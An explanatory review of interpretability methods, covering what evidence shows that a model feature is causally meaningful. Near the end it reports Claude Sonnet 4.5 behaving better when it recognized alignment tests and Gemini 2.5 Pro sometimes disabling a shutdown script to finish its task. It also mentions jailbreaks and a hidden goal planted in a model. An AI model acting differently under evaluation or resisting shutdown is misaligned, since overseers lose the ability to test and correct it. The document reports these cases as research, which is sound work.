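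On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammar tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as swapping the whole activation, while the other methods rarely score higher than that swap. Given the earlier results, DAS's large lead is poor evidence that it locates features more accurately. The comparison doesn't carry over directly to RAVEL, where swapping the whole activation also changes the other attributes.

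Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole activation measures the size of the effect but doesn't show whether the direction is the right one. In the small network that outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, the supposed illusion has exactly the same effect as the whole hidden layer, so the comparison would not reveal a problem. Many directions can match the effect of the whole activation, and training DAS to match it picks one of them. The validated direction for name order has a larger effect than the whole activation. This shows that some of the effect comes from the choice of direction, but the direction can still overlap heavily with one that the model uses.

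The theory is also less accurate in the middle of a network than at the end. At 4,894 of the places tested, at least one trained direction had a larger effect than the theory's predicted maximum, mostly through changes in attention. The finding that DAS has a larger effect than the whole doesn't depend on this approximation, since the researchers measured both effects directly.

### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

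A direction is a limited way to connect a model's activations to a concept. If the model represents the concept in a more complicated way, a more flexible map might find it where DAS can't. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows what goes wrong if the map is too flexible.

Causal abstraction is the theory behind DAS. A researcher proposes an algorithm, such as "check the order of the names, then choose the one that isn't repeated", and looks for a map between the algorithm's variables and the model's activations. The algorithm counts as a description of the model if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the matching part of the activation always lead to the same answer. DAS allows only maps that rotate the activation, but causal abstraction allows any reversible map.

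Sutter and colleagues proved that, without a restriction on the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs give different activations at every layer, that each layer can lead to every possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Roughly speaking, an activation then identifies the whole input, so a powerful enough map can compute the algorithm's answer and choose an activation that produces it. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the model.

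The researchers found that such maps can also be learned in practice. They trained reversible neural networks as maps for Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the task with the two names. The maps reached 100% accuracy on held-out interventions even when the model's weights were random and it couldn't do the task. They could also fit the algorithm, though less accurately, to the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. In a separate experiment with a small network that compares pairs of vectors, maps limited to rotations worked worse in the last layer. This seemed to show where the network stored the intermediate results, but the difference between layers vanished with more flexible maps.

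This result has some limits. One algorithm for the comparison task stayed at about 50% accuracy with every map, probably because even the flexible maps weren't powerful enough. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a map learned from limited data will work on new inputs, so testing on very different inputs may still expose a bad map.

Restricting the map to rotations helps. In the largest Pythia model, a rotation came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, so we can learn something about the training from its success. But the restriction assumes that the model represents its variables linearly, so the method can't establish that it does. The restriction also doesn't prevent every false success. Makelov and colleagues found a linear direction in an MLP with random weights, and Tanyel and Ayvaz used linear directions to exceed the effect of the whole activation.

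## What evidence makes a feature causally meaningful

Researchers can find directions that change a model's answer even in a layer with random weights, so a successful intervention isn't enough to show that a model uses a feature. How much evidence a researcher needs depends on what they claim, and they might mean any of five things by "the France feature."

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the evidence leaves open |
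|---|---|---|
| The feature's value shows whether a text concerns France. | Accurate predictions on new texts, including texts where related concepts, such as the French language, vary separately | Whether changing the feature affects the model |
| Changing the feature changes what the model writes about France. | Interventions on new prompts, with random edits of the same size for comparison | Whether other behaviour changes too |
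| Changing the feature changes nothing else. | Measurements of other concepts and general abilities at the same strength, with an edit that does nothing for comparison | Whether behaviour that nobody measured changes, and whether the model uses the feature when nobody intervenes |
| The model normally uses the feature this way. | Effects from values that occur on real inputs, plus evidence of what sets the feature and which later parts respond to it | Whether other features do the same job |
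| The feature is the unique or natural unit for France. | A thorough search that finds no equally good alternative, and the same feature turning up in new training runs and dictionaries of other sizes | Whether other models use the same unit |

A claim further down the table doesn't always imply the ones above it. A feature can steer a concept that it never detects, as Bal's toy model showed. If a model normally uses one variable for both tense and sentiment, changing that variable would have side effects even if the researcher had described the model correctly. Conversely, Guo, Li and Chen's two-coordinate example shows that a feature can track a concept perfectly and have no effect.

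### Three levels of causal questions

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about features using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of question, from lowest to highest: whether two things occur together (association), whether changing one changes the other (intervention), and whether the outcome in a particular case would have been different if something had been changed (counterfactual). Evidence at one level can't by itself establish a claim at a higher one. Their main example is refusal, where $\mathbf{h}$ is the model's state at some layer and $y$ records whether it refuses.

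| Level | Question | Quantity | What a positive answer supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does the state at this layer predict refusal? | $p(y \mid \mathbf{h})$ compared with $p(y)$ | A probe can read refusal from this layer. |
| Intervention | Does setting the state to $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ change how often the model refuses? | $p(y \mid do(\mathbf{h} = \tilde{\mathbf{h}}))$ compared with $p(y)$ | Edits here change refusal under the tested conditions. |
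| Counterfactual | Would $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ have made the model refuse this particular jailbreak, $\mathbf{x}_0$? | $y_{\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \tilde{\mathbf{h}}}(\mathbf{x}_0)$ | This edit would have stopped this jailbreak. |

Even a successful intervention doesn't show that researchers have found the model's refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work on new jailbreaks.

An average effect also doesn't show how steering changed individual responses. When O'Brien and colleagues steered a refusal feature in Llama, refusals of unsafe requests rose from 60% to 80%. The same increase could come from adding 20 refusals per 100 requests and removing none, or from adding 40 and removing 20. In the second case, steering makes the model comply with 20 unsafe requests it would otherwise have refused. This is a realistic worry because steering vectors often have the opposite of the intended effect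 on individual prompts.

Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for the simplest cases, because an experimenter can run the same prompt with and without an edit and compare the outputs. It is harder to decide what to hold fixed, a problem they also raise. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's film-review example, swapping one direction had a large effect when the model's attention could change in response and a small one when the researchers held attention fixed. Researchers therefore need to specify whether attention may change before they can say what the model would have answered if that direction had carried a negative value.

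In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half of 186 claims could be read as stronger than the methods supported. A common example was calling a patching result "the circuit" for a behaviour. Patching shows that changing a component is enough to shift the output, but the behaviour might survive without that component. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so it is better evidence of unclear language than of wrong conclusions.

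### Stating the quantity and the edits

The claim "changing the France feature changes the answer" is at the right level but too vague to test, because it leaves out the size of the edit, the prompts and the output to measure. Joshi and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question, and the class of interventions it covers. For a refusal feature, an estimand could be the average change in the log-odds of refusal, over a stated set of requests, when the feature goes from its value on a harmless request to its value on a harmful one. Holding the feature at ten times its highest natural value gives a different estimand, and a result for one may not hold for the other.

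Some disagreements shrink once the quantities have names, as with the two studies that seemed to conflict over gradients but had calculated different things.

Even a precise question may not have a unique answer. A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence and stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Often the evidence leaves an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the available tests can't tell apart. What can be identified therefore depends on which experiments are possible. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same but can be separated with a magnet.

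The same problem arises in an autoencoder. Let $z_1$ stand for past tense and $z_2$ for positive sentiment, and let the activation be $z_1\mathbf{d}_1 + z_2\mathbf{d}_2$. Now define two other features, $u_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $u_2 = z_1 - z_2$. Then

$$z_1\mathbf{d}_1 + z_2\mathbf{d}_2 = u_1\,\frac{\mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_2}{2} + u_2\,\frac{\mathbf{d}_1 - \mathbf{d}_2}{2}$$

Both pairs reconstruct the activation perfectly, so reconstruction error can't distinguish them. A linear classifier can also recover tense from either pair, because $z_1 = (u_1 + u_2)/2$. But raising $u_1$ by 1 raises both $z_1$ and $z_2$ by one half, so it changes tense and sentiment equally.

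Different uses need different degrees of identification. According to Joshi and colleagues, a classifier works even if the features are linear mixtures of the concepts. Steering needs at least the right subspace for each concept, and editing knowledge needs the individual features. A sparsity penalty helps rule out mixtures, because the mixed features $u_1$ and $u_2$ are both active even when only one concept is present. But it can also lead to the wrong features, as when an SAE merges "short" with "starts with S".

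Some methods are guaranteed to recover concepts under certain assumptions. The sparse shift autoencoder, for example, learns from pairs of texts and recovers the concepts that vary between them, up to their order and scale. It can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in those pairs. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether steering the recovered concepts will be selective, and in Mueller and colleagues' experiment it wasn't.

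### Edits that change several variables at once

Many philosophical theories treat a cause as something that can be manipulated to change its effect. *Causation and manipulability* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys several of them. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward proposed, roughly, that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. To count as an intervention, a change must take full control of X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes. It must also affect Y only through X and be independent of Y's other causes.

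A barometer shows why these conditions matter. Low air pressure makes the needle fall and also brings storms. Pushing the needle down by hand is an intervention on the reading, and it doesn't cause a storm. Lowering the air pressure also moves the needle, but it can affect the weather without acting through the needle. Someone who treated the pressure change as an intervention on the reading would wrongly conclude that barometers cause storms.

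Philosophers call a manipulation "fat-handed" if it is meant to test whether X causes Y but also changes other causes of Y. Many edits to features seem to be fat-handed. In the earlier example with overlapping directions, adding (1, 0) to an activation raised the country reading by 1 and the language reading by 0.6. Suppose the logit of "French" rises by 2 for each unit of the language reading and doesn't depend on the country at all. The edit still raises this logit by 1.2, so an experimenter who thinks it changes only the country will wrongly conclude that the country affects the logit. The corrected edit, (1, −0.75), raises the country reading by the same amount without changing the logit. The patching illusion is similar because the patch changes a dormant coordinate along with the one that distinguishes the inputs.

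A side effect makes an edit fat-handed only if it bypasses the variable being edited. If a model works out the continent from the country, changing the country should change the continent too, and Woodward's conditions allow this because the effect runs through the country. A selectivity score counts both kinds of side effect, so a low score could mean that the edit changed several variables directly or that it changed one variable with many consequences.

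A researcher needs a list of variables before applying these conditions. Any edit to a feature changes many entries of the activation, which is harmless because those entries make up the feature. But a researcher who has chosen $u_1$ and $u_2$ as the variables can intervene cleanly on $u_1$ and still change both tense and sentiment. So clean interventions don't by themselves show that the researcher has chosen the right variables.

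To show that a model normally uses a feature, researchers need to combine several kinds of evidence. The direction for name order in GPT-2 small is one of the better-supported examples, because Makelov and colleagues checked what sets it, what responds to it, and how it affects the answer. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing both whether restoring a component brings a behaviour back and whether disrupting it makes the behaviour disappear. However, disrupting a feature that the model uses can leave the behaviour intact, because backup components may take over.

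### Many explanations that fit equally well

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest is removed. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

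This ambiguity comes partly from the choice of threshold. In the table, a neuron's value is the average of the two inputs. The neuron acts as an OR gate if values above 0.25 count as 1, and as an AND gate if only values above 0.75 do.

| Inputs | Neuron's value | With a threshold of 0.25 | With a threshold of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
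| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The researchers got similar results when they started from an algorithm. They wrote down two algorithms for computing XOR and looked for neurons where interchange interventions always had the effect that one of these algorithms predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. DAS searches for matches by the same standard, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model uses only the proposed algorithm.

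As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer interpretations, though the decline levelled off after four gates.

These networks had only four distinct inputs, apart from some added noise, which is too few to rule out many possibilities. Language models process far more varied text, which might narrow the possibilities, as computing several gates did. But they also have far more parts, which might add to them. In a larger network that Méloux and colleagues trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These experiments don't show which effect is stronger in a language model.

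*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by some of the same researchers, distinguishes two causes of the ambiguity. The first is underspecification, where several explanations fit the same observations. Restricting what counts as an acceptable explanation helps with this. The second is overdetermination, where several parts of the network are each sufficient for the behaviour, as with backup heads. More targeted interventions help in that case. Preferring the simplest explanation often isn't enough, because many can be equally simple.

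SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, but a fairly good reconstruction is weak evidence that they have found the features behind those activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 features on them. When all the directions were equally common, a Top-K SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none, and one of these found only 3 of the 3,200. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, the Top-K SAE recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, mostly the most common ones. This is a hard test, with 32 directions for every dimension.

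Some apparent effects of SAE features may also come from the SAE rather than the model. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) set one feature to zero in small Pythia models and recorded the effect on the next layer's SAE. Across five public pairs of Top-K SAEs, the set of active features changed 74% to 89% of the time, and the features that switched on or off accounted for most of the effect. But in a test on subject–verb agreement, converting these switches back into activations gave a larger change than had occurred in the model itself. Part of the switching therefore seems to come from the SAE's rule of keeping only the $K$ largest values.

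Even the feature that most closely matches a concept may not be specific to it. In an SAE for GPT-2 small, Bal found that a few features were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts.

For control, uniqueness often doesn't matter. If two features change a behaviour equally well and without side effects, an engineer can use either. Méloux and colleagues point out that physics has two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that use different quantities but make the same predictions. Uniqueness does matter when someone removes one feature for a dangerous capability and concludes that the capability is gone, because another feature may still support it.

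### Comparisons with random models and random features

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of places it tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends checking analyses of language models in a similar way, by running the same analysis on a model that can't contain the mechanism. In the paper's test on a BERT model with random weights, a simple probe could still predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

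In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on the activations. A language model then described each feature and was scored on how well it could use the description to judge which tokens activated the feature. In many settings, the scores were similar for random and trained models, especially the larger ones. They fell close to chance only in a control where each token got a new random vector every time it appeared.

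The descriptions of the random models' features may well be accurate. Even a random network gives the word "France" a consistent activation, so an SAE can find a feature that fires on it. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model learned the feature or uses it for anything. Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores did not reflect. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represent more abstract concepts, while in random models they still tended to respond to only one or a few tokens.

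Those experiments didn't include interventions, but Korznikov and colleagues tested random baselines on RAVEL. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while restricting what training could change.

| SAE | What training could change | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Everything | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | The encoder, and the feature directions as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points | About 0.73, and up to 0.78 |
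| Frozen encoder | The feature directions and the thresholds for activation | 0.63 |
| Frozen decoder | The encoder only | 0.57–0.62 |

The researchers conclude that performance on causal editing can't distinguish learned features from random ones, but the table supports a narrower conclusion. Only the soft-frozen SAE matches the ordinary one, and its directions aren't very random because training had plenty of room to change them. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 at right angles to it, which training can point almost anywhere. For comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

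The fully frozen directions are a better test of randomness, and they score clearly lower. But an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5 on RAVEL if the model answers the questions correctly, so random directions seem to provide roughly a third to a half of the ordinary SAE's gain over that baseline. They can do this because the benchmark trains a mask to choose among more than 70,000 features by their effects on the answers, and with so many to choose from, the training can find a combination of random directions that partly works. A RAVEL score of 0.72 therefore shows how well a search over an SAE's features can do, and is weaker evidence that the individual features match the model's own variables.

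The best comparison depends on the claim. Using a model with random weights tests whether a result depends on what the model learned. Using random directions in the trained model tests whether the result depends on the chosen direction, and shuffling the labels tests whether the method would find a pattern in any data. These checks can take little compute, because the smallest possible p-value with $B$ random comparisons is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 are enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

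### Is a useful result enough?

Many researchers see less need for all this evidence if an intervention is useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It recommends starting from a practical goal, finding a "proxy task" that measures progress towards it, and using the simplest method that works.

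The main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's alignment tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it had become better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They could learn this without showing that the vector was the only or most natural way to represent the concept. But reading the 8% as behaviour that the awareness had been hiding assumes that subtracting the vector didn't also cause misbehaviour directly. Steering with random vectors of the same size partly checks that assumption.

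Sometimes the simplest intervention that directly tests an explanation of a model's behavior is a change to the prompt, which doesn't involve features. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

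Nanda and colleagues also give a mixed verdict on SAEs, which they had studied for much of 2024. They had expected classifiers built from SAE features to work better on new kinds of data, but this was mostly false. SAEs were also no better than simple steering vectors at suppressing test awareness. But SAEs had helped researchers discover things they weren't looking for, such as features for whether a model knows facts about a person or place, and a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. The team concluded that SAEs are good for finding unknown concepts, but that a purpose-built dataset works better once researchers know what to study.

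This seems right, so an SAE can be valuable even if its features control a model poorly. A feature is useful if it suggests a hypothesis that other methods can then test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements, but it applies them to practical benchmarks because a random feature might pass those too.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task doesn't show when a method will work elsewhere. Suppose a steering vector makes a model refuse the harmful requests in a benchmark. The vector might strengthen the model's recognition of harm, or it might make the model more likely to refuse bluntly worded requests. If every harmful request in the benchmark is blunt, both explanations predict the same score. Only the first predicts that the vector will also increase refusals of politely worded requests for the same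 information, which a careful attacker would send.

In support, Joshi and colleagues cite edited facts that revert when someone rephrases the question, and steering strengths that are no longer suitable for unfamiliar prompts. They also cite the poor performance of SAE classifiers on new kinds of data, which they attribute to training data that didn't determine which features should generalize. Nanda and colleagues instead take the same kind of result as evidence that proxy tasks work, because one of those tasks exposed a weakness that could have gone unnoticed through years of better reconstruction scores.

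The two sides agree on a good deal in practice. Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers can optimize too hard for a proxy, and they advise testing on different data. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. Testing on different data would also separate the two explanations of the refusal vector. The two sides still disagree about how to choose the tests. Joshi and colleagues would start from the assumptions under which a feature is identifiable and check whether they hold where people will use the feature.

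But the assumptions behind that approach may be hard to check in a large model. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated their framework by predicting failures in advance. Researchers could do this by writing down, before they try an intervention, the kinds of prompts on which its assumptions should fail, and then checking whether these predictions are more accurate than ones based on benchmark scores alone.
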